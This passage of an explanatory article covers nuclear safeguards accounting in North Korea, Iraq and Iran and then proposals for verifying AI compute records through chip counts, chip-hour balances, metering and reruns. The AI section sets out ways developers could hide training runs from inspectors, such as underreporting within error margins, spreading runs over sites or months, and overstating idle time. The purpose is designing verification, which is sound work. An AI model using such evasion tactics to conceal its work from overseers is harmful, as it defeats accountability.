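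**Age.** One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate:

| Time since purification | Americium-241 atoms per 1,000 remaining plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 |
| 2 years | 102 |
| 3 years | 156 |

The ratio used to date plutonium is the same in a speck as in a kilogram, so inspectors can date it using a wipe from a glovebox. North Korea's declaration implied that its plutonium was all the same age, but the samples pointed to separate reprocessing efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

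The 1989 date is easier to dispute than the 1991 date, because the sample would look too old if workers had failed to remove all the americium in 1990 or if older plutonium had contaminated the glovebox. Neither problem could make plutonium purified in 1990 appear to date from 1991, but purifying it a second time could. The ages therefore contradict the claim of a single campaign without proving that the state had more plutonium than it declared.

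The plutonium's isotopic composition was better evidence that some was missing. A reactor first turns uranium into plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of that becomes plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change the proportions of the two isotopes. The product and the traces left in the waste should therefore have contained the same share of plutonium-240 if they came from the same fuel, but their shares differed.

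An invented account shows why this matters even when the quantities balance:

| | Plutonium (g) | Share of plutonium-240 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel dissolved | 105 | Not measured |
| Product | 100 | 3% |
| Waste | 5 | 2% |

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, and an inspector who weighed everything would find all the declared plutonium. But if the fuel was uniform, it could not have produced both the product and the waste. If all 5 g in the waste came from other fuel, and the plant normally loses about a twentieth of its plutonium to waste, that fuel should also have yielded about 95 g of product that is missing from the account.

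The IAEA also calculated from the composition that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea said. More irradiation produces more plutonium in each rod, so North Korea had probably separated a larger amount.

*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states more cautiously that the product, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with one another and with a single campaign.

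North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences in irradiation between rods. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these answers might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glovebox measurements. That seems right, since old waste in a tank does not explain fresh plutonium in a glovebox. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its account.

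### Why the amount stayed unknown

Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have processed more fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded at most a few tens of extra grams of plutonium, or it might have taken many more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. Inspectors could not tell from the samples which explanation was right, because a wipe shows what kinds of plutonium have passed through a glovebox but almost nothing about the amount. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

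Examining the waste could have narrowed the range, since its volume and composition depend on how much fuel a plant has dissolved. Satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden two waste sites near the laboratory. One was a two-storey building whose lower floor was concealed by banks of earth. Trenches that might have held pipes led to it from the plant. Inspectors had walked through the upper floor in September 1992, before they received this information, and had seen no sign of a basement. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying the site was military.

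The fuel in the reactor core could also have been used to check North Korea's account. If it had been there since the reactor started in 1986, as North Korea maintained, rods from known positions should have shown the irradiation expected after eight years. Rods loaded later would have shown less. The IAEA therefore asked in 1994 to select a few hundred rods as they came out of the core. North Korea unloaded the core quickly and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The inspectors declined because they would no longer know where in the reactor each rod had been, and so how much irradiation to expect.

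In 1994 Albright estimated, based partly on intelligence, that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium. He warned that such estimates could be too high, because nobody wanted to be the one who had underestimated. The IAEA's Board had not needed a figure for the missing plutonium in April 1993, when it found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

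### Iraq: accurate accounts beside a secret programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq reported a modest stock of nuclear material, the most sensitive of which was highly enriched fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors checked the fuel against the records about twice a year, and it matched every time. As far as anyone has established, those entries were true, so a larger sample would have produced the same result.

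After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear work and gave the IAEA access to places that Iraq had never declared. With the help of intelligence, inspectors found a large programme to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate a beam of uranium into its isotopes. The programme used uranium that Iraq had left out of its reports. Some of this uranium came from Iraq's own phosphate deposits, so transit matching could not detect it.

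Part of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, near the fuel that inspectors were counting. Routine inspections gave inspectors no general right to enter neighbouring buildings. Rosenthal and colleagues count the discovery among the challenges that led the IAEA to strengthen its system.

Iraq had also secretly irradiated uranium in a declared, safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from the uranium. The declared fuel stayed in place, so every item on the list would have passed a check. To detect the irradiation, inspectors would have needed samples from the equipment that handled the irradiated uranium, or signs in the reactor that extra material had been inside.

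A more serious plan came to light in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb with it. The Gulf War interrupted the effort, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel.

Accountancy would have detected that theft, though perhaps too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn material in irradiated fuel into weapon components in one to three months. If Iraq had removed the fuel just after an inspection, it would have had up to six months before the next one. By checking every item at that visit, inspectors would have had a 100% chance of detecting the removal, but Iraq would already have had time to finish the conversion. For this plan, the time between inspections mattered more than the sample size.

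### Iran: a small shortage and a larger one

In 2003 Iran acknowledged that in 1991 it had imported natural uranium, including about a tonne of uranium hexafluoride, without reporting it. Inspectors found that about 1.9 kg of the hexafluoride was missing from two small cylinders. Iran said the missing material had leaked through the valves.

Iran's explanation was false, though plausible, since the compound readily turns to gas and a poor valve will release it. Inspectors took wipe samples at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran and found particles of enriched uranium, which did not fit Iran's account of its work. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas there to test centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

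The missing hexafluoride contained only about 1.3 kg of uranium. An SQ of natural uranium is about 10 tonnes, so the shortage was less than a seven-thousandth of the amount that safeguards are meant to detect. No inspection plan based on that goal would have been designed to find so small a shortage. Weighing the cylinders revealed it because there were few of them and their recorded contents were known. But this was 12 years after the import, and the cylinders could be weighed only once they were on the list.

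The shortage in the accounts of the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, also in Tehran, was larger. Iran had made uranium metal there and declared 270.7 kg of natural uranium in metal and process waste left over from experiments between 1995 and 2002. When inspectors measured this material in August 2011, they found 19.8 kg less than declared, or about 7%.

The operator's figure did not match the inspectors', which is the comparison the D statistic makes. In 2014 the IAEA reassessed the 20 kg difference as within the uncertainties of the accounts and measurements. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a separate waste store is 25%, which would be 68 kg if the whole 270.7 kg were waste. Metal can be measured much better than that, so the true uncertainty must have been smaller, by an amount that depends on the mix of metal and waste. The reassessment removed the grounds for calling the declaration false,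 but 20 kg could still have gone somewhere else.

An IAEA assessment from May 2025 covered four places where Iran had carried out nuclear work or kept material without declaring it. Wipe samples had revealed uranium particles at three of them. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, says in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* that the assessment gave clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme.

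### Iran's stockpile since June 2025

Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June 2026, estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had on the first day. Most of it was hexafluoride:

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
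| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |
| **Total as hexafluoride** | **9,040.5** | **651** |

Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The most enriched material made up about a twentieth of the hexafluoride by weight but contained up to 10.6 significant quantities of uranium-235.

The IAEA based the total on Iran's reports up to 12 June, its own earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. When the attacks began, it had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched up to 60%, or about 98% of it. The other 8 kg is an estimate.

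Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The newest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, still gives no verified figure for the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring can't go ahead under threat of attack, but says it intends to resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

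The IAEA's head told its Board in November 2025 that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, so the news agency overstates when it says the Bushehr power plant is the only one they have visited since June 2025. By the period covered in the June 2026 report, though, inspectors had access to only one of the 22 declared facilities, Bushehr. The reactor there uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so checking it gives inspectors no information about the highly enriched stock.

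### What an old inventory is worth without access

Since the attacks, Iran has not reported what happened to the material at the affected sites, and nobody has taken a verified ending inventory, so inspectors can't calculate material unaccounted for (MUF). They also can't calculate the operator-inspector difference (D), because they have no new measurements. Inspectors have checked no items at these sites in that time, so the sampling formula gives a detection probability of zero.

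The recorded amount would still be 440.9 kg whether all the cylinders were intact, bombs had burst some of them, Iran had moved them to another site, or it had enriched the contents further. As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

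Satellite images help only a little. By February 2026 the IAEA had seen in them regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency had good reason to ask for access, and did, but the images can't show whether a vehicle carried a cylinder of uranium.

Inspectors normally rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits showing that material they have measured is still there and unchanged. The IAEA has lost this continuity for all the declared material at the affected sites, so inspectors can no longer rely on old measurements to confirm what is there now.

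The Associated Press notes that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such highly enriched material, and 17 months had passed by the time of the November report. FDD explains that under the criteria in force in 2000, the IAEA counted its timeliness goal as missed if inspectors completed the required checks in less than 70% of the intervals.

Access alone would not settle the question. Suppose inspectors return and find 400 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one SQ. Iran might say that the bombing had destroyed a few cylinders. Hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium compounds behind, so inspectors could look for contamination and damaged containers. But they might be unable to collect and weigh what was left under a collapsed tunnel, in which case the dispute would resemble one over hold-up.

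Inspectors have no verified starting figure for one facility, an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the attacks began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report as saying that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Without the location, inspectors cannot define a material balance area for the plant.

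None of this shows that Iran's last stockpile declaration was false. Inspectors could test Iran's false 2003 claim about a leak, but they have had no chance to test its present inventory.

### What exposed each case

Inspectors could not have exposed any of these cases by auditing the books alone, because the states had either left the material out of every document or, as with Iran's cylinders, recorded a false amount that only a measurement could disprove.

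| Case | What exposed it | Could checks of listed items have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's extra plutonium separations | Isotopic evidence, with outside intelligence about the waste sites | Only by analysing composition and age; the declared quantity could have passed |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Access to undeclared places, guided by intelligence | No |
| Iraq's secret plutonium | Wider access and disclosure after the war | No, because the declared fuel was still there |
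| Iraq's plan to take declared fuel | Disclosure after a defection | Yes, but possibly months after the removal |
| Iran's missing hexafluoride | Remeasurement revealed the shortage; isotopic evidence from a workshop undermined the explanation | Yes, once Iran had declared the cylinders |
| Jabr Ibn Hayan uranium | Remeasurement, though the IAEA later judged the difference to be within uncertainty | Yes, if the loss was large compared with the measurement error |
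| Iran's undeclared locations | Outside intelligence, access and environmental samples | No |
| Iran's stockpile since June 2025 | Nothing so far; its present state is unknown | Not until inspectors regain access |

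## Applying the method to self-reported AI compute records

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep their own records of the computing they do, much as nuclear operators keep records of their material. Governments are interested in these records because the amount of computing that goes into an AI model, usually called compute, roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed checking such records with methods adapted from nuclear safeguards.

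A complete report would list the specialised chips a company holds, where each one is, and how much computing time each training run or service used. A training run produces a model from data. Specialists usually measure its size in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

### Two proposals from 2023

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Developers would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the saved fingerprints. The developer would then have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint.

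A single chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it, so the sample size follows the same logic as the IAEA's. One complication is that a chip may have taken part without saving a fingerprint. In its simplest form, Shavit's formula for the number of checks is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))

where p is the target detection probability, q is the share of chips that took part, and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day over t days. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days.

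Shavit estimated how many checks inspectors would need to make to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If there were 10 million chips, they would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 100 million chips would require over 2,000 inspectors.

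*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states could keep accounts of the chips themselves. Each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip on its territory. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. They would also count the chips in server rooms to find any that were not on the list. For a world with 2.5 billion chips, Baker calculated that inspectors would need 580,000 checks a year to detect a violation involving 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it involved 100,000. Baker roughly estimated that the IAEA checks 140,000 items a year.

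### What companies have to report in December 2026

The European Union has the clearest reporting duty. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 operations in training, or is expected to. Every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small, must also document the compute, training time and energy use, and hand over the relevant information on request. These duties have applied since August 2025. They concern models, so a company does not have to list its chips.

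In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report any group of computers capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The headline suggests that the auditors will monitor model safety, which is different from checking compute records.

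Congress is also considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and user, which would be similar to a nuclear inventory ledger. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

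### One account for chips and another for their use

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training to uranium enrichment, but notes that the analogy is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Inspectors can work out how much uranium a plant could have enriched by counting its centrifuges, but not how much it did enrich. Compute therefore needs two accounts, one for chips and one for chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one hour of one chip's time.

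Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 IAEA tools and matched the physical inventory listing (PIL) with a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centres. Krawec rated the report's feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand it, and the feasibility of voluntary reports of compute use as medium.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. It also describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors compare the computing a data centre could have done with the uses its operator has declared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how this could help an honest developer. If the developer's verified workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres, there was no room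 for a secret training run.

In the table, "inference" marks parallels that rest on how the two kinds of account work, not on a published proposal.

| Nuclear accounts | Compute accounts | Basis for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory changes | Chip purchases, sales and transfers | Inference |
| Measured waste | Chips destroyed or scrapped | Inference |
| Physical inventory listing | A data centre's list of chips | Krawec |
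| Random checks of listed items | Random checks of serial numbers | Baker |
| Mailbox declarations | A minimum time that chips must stay on site | Baker |
| Operating records | Logs of the work each chip did | Inference |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | Available chip-hours minus recorded chip-hours | Inference from compute accounting |
| Correctness and completeness | Checks for false declarations and for undeclared uses | Baker and colleagues |

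Scrapped chips would deserve the same suspicion as nuclear waste, because a company could report destroying a chip but keep using it. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the destruction, or that companies could store old chips until they are obsolete.

### Counting the chips

Suppose an invented data centre declares 50,000 chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing. The ordinary sample size formula gives these results:

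| Missing chips | Checks needed | Operations the missing chips could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 1,476 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 12,943 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The last column uses Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training runs at half this peak speed, which Baker and colleagues describe as common. At that rate, about 630 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a year, so 1,000 chips is a reasonable goal amount for this data centre. Finding ten missing chips would take about 12,900 checks, more than a quarter of the total, but in a year those chips could do only about a sixtieth of the work needed to reach the threshold. The goal amount would have to be smaller for faster chips.

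A group of companies, or a government that controls them, could spread the loss over many sites. If each of 100 data centres is missing ten chips, 150 checks at any one site have only a 3% chance of finding a gap. But if inspectors make 150 checks at every site, their overall chance of finding one is still 95%. For this reason, Shavit recommends treating all chip owners as one large owner. Inspecting only the companies under suspicion would miss most of the chips.

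Chips are easier to verify than drums of powder in that a serial number either matches the list or does not, so inspectors have no measurement error to allow for. They still need to check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its logging. A count also shows only which chips are present on the day of the visit, so a company that knows the date could bring back chips it has been using elsewhere.

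A March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to verify location. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, since predictable dates would also defeat nuclear inspections of material that moves in and out of a facility.

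### Balancing the chip-hours

Even if every chip is present, the company may have used some of them for work it did not declare. The 50,000 chips provide 50,000 chip-years of computing time in a year, and an invented account might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-years |
|---|---|
| Available | 50,000 |
| Minus declared training runs | 21,000 |
| Minus declared services for users | 20,000 |
| Minus smaller experiments | 4,000 |
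| Minus idle time and repairs | 4,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1,000** |

A compute account has no beginning or ending inventory, because unused chip-hours can't be stored. Idle time plays a similar role to waste in a nuclear balance. An operator could overstate idle time to make the records add up, unless a meter showed whether the chips were idle.

Suppose the inspectors' estimate of yearly use has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 5%, or 2,500 chip-years. The gap of 1,000 chip-years is well within the normal range, although it would be enough for a training run above the EU threshold. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the alarm level is about 4,100 chip-years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting hidden use only if it reached about 8,250 chip-years, or 3.3 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the data centre's annual capacity and enough for about 13 runs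 at the EU threshold.

A single hidden run of 10^25 operations would take about 630 chip-years and would trigger the alarm only 8% of the time, hardly more often than honest records would. Detecting it reliably would require an uncertainty of about 0.4%, which is close to the IAEA's standard of 0.3% for uranium fuel plants.

More frequent balances would help detect a run completed quickly. The standard deviation for one month is about 210 chip-years, so a run that used 630 chip-years in that month would trigger the alarm 92% of the time. If the developer spread the run evenly over the year, each month's excess would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the months together would not help if the same error affected them all.

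### What inspectors could measure

The simplest check uses figures that developers already have to document. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare two estimates of the computation used in a training run. One is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their efficiency and the time they ran. The other is calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a difference by a factor of more than ten as implausible. A developer that had used 1.9 × 10^25 operations could therefore report just under 10^25 and attribute the difference to the method.

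Both estimates also depend on the developer's own figures, so the comparison would not detect fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Some differences between the estimates may come from the rules for counting compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in these rules create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for clearer standards.

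Regulators could get a second set of records from cloud companies, which rent computers to many AI developers and already log their use for billing. Comparing the two sets would be like matching a shipper's report with a receiver's. The comparison works less well if the developer owns the data centre or splits a run among several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators would need help from other governments.

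**Electricity.** Power meters could show fairly easily how many chip-hours a data centre used. It is much harder to decide how many the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, varies from under 1% to about 90%. One of their methods assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

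At an assumed utilisation of 50%, a declared run of 10^25 operations would take about 630 chip-years. An honest developer that achieved only 40% would have used about 790, and the extra 160 would look suspicious. If the inspectors assumed 40% and the developer secretly achieved 50%, it would have 160 chip-years to spare for undeclared work. The error is about a fifth of the total in either case, so the 5% in the example above is optimistic.

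Inspectors could also try to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The conversion depends on the type of arithmetic, the movement of data, the temperature and the wear on the chips. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also repeat some operations during training to save memory, so they perform more than the number of unique operations in the declaration. Baker and colleagues think accurate estimates may be possible for a known type of workload, but the same power reading could fit more than one type. A few standard meters are enough to measure a whole building, but measuring individual chips precisely may require changes to every server.

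Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a device on the cables could record this network traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft from MIRI, an AI research institute in California, proposes adding such devices to existing data centres. Inspectors would check random parts of a record the operator had already committed to, for the same reason that nuclear inspectors fix the item list before drawing a sample. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

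**Records from the chips.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce signed measurements of their own activity. A digital signature makes a measurement difficult to alter afterwards, but inspectors also have to trust the chip that made the measurement. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on physical inspections to find the damage. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

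Computing leaves no stock of material to measure again, so inspectors would check past work by repeating some of it. They can do this if the developer has kept the data, the program and the intermediate results. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would choose parts of it at random. If the records for 50 of a run's 1,000 segments were false, rerunning 59 segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50.

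The rerun must also give nearly the same result when the record is honest. Rounding differences can change the results of training, although Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the effects were small compared with the signs of cheating. For inference, which means running a finished model, they conclude that exact repetition is feasible if operators control six sources of variation, such as random number generators and rounding. A successful rerun shows that the declared work could have produced the declared result, but the chips may also have done other work, so inspectors still need the chip-hour balance.

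*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine several of these methods. It says measurements of power, heat and network traffic from outside a data centre give only "some clues", and also calls for cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips. The measuring devices would need protection from both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of reading instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and letting the owner examine some of the instruments for hidden functions.

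There is still little evidence for most of these methods. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents, and listed pilot programmes among the remaining work. In an online discussion of the draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, its author recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

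### Purpose, copies and trade secrets

Inspectors can learn little about the purpose of computing from its amount. A nuclear inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60%, by contrast, has learned something important from the material itself. According to Shavit, training a beneficial model and training one for criminal use require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. The same chips can also run climate models and other non-AI work. Inspectors may therefore need to examine the program and the data even when the account includes every chip-hour.

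Models also differ from plutonium in that a thief can copy one without leaving a shortage. Shavit notes that once a developer has trained a model in breach of the rules, anyone who has it can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. A balance of chip-hours might reveal the training, but no balance would show how many copies exist or where they are.

A finished model may contain some evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from a model's test results, since models generally perform better when developers use more compute. This is a little like the isotopic evidence from North Korea, which came from the product rather than the operator's records. Estimates from test results are much less precise, because better training methods can produce the same performance with less compute.

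Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI than in most nuclear plants. The data, code and models inspectors would want to see are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and records of inference can contain private messages or medical information. Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on a small group of computers that both sides have secured, which would report only whether the declaration had passed. They estimate that storing the data would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so the main objection is the risk of a leak.

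A simple pass or fail would also give inspectors little information when a result was unclear. When this happens, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then take larger samples, and receive more information if the doubt remains. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some of its computers during the investigation.

### Chips and data centres that are not on the list

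All these checks start from a list of declared chips. If inspectors don't know about a data centre, they have no serial numbers to sample from it and no chip-hours to balance. Nuclear inspectors faced the same completeness problem in Iraq. The MIRI draft leaves unknown data centres out of scope, as a problem that is more political than technical. Its author agrees in the discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that such sites would defeat the proposed system.

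Smuggled chips already escape the records. US rules forbid the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts smuggled sales at $2.5 billion. Both organisations support the Chip Security Act. Their figures measure the dollar value of the chips rather than the number smuggled.

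A rough conversion still shows why the amount matters. $1 billion would buy 25,000 H100s if each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. Running for a year at half their peak speed, those chips could do about 40 times the work needed to reach the EU threshold. The true number could be quite different, since black-market prices vary and newer chips cost more but do more work.

Chip accounts would have one advantage over uranium accounts because a state cannot easily produce its own supply of advanced chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. If TSMC reported every chip it made, and each buyer reported every purchase and resale, an authority could match their reports as the IAEA matches shipments with receipts. A smuggled chip would appear as a sale with no matching location.

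That would not help with chips sold before the accounts began. In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these chips, and governments might be unable to find some of them. Inspectors would have no earlier balance to compare with a company's first declaration, as with a state's first nuclear report. Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

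People disagree about whether electronic tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could implement them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale and could make chips less secure. Physical checks avoid that security risk, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but only in data centres that let them in.

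To find the others, authorities would need satellite images, records of electricity and equipment purchases, and people willing to talk. A large AI project can involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for reporting violations. They are unsure how well these channels would work against an employer that divides up information and chooses loyal staff. Judging by the nuclear record, outside information would be essential. Baker counted four countries where the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of them the investigation began mainly or entirely because of a tip from an intelligence agency.
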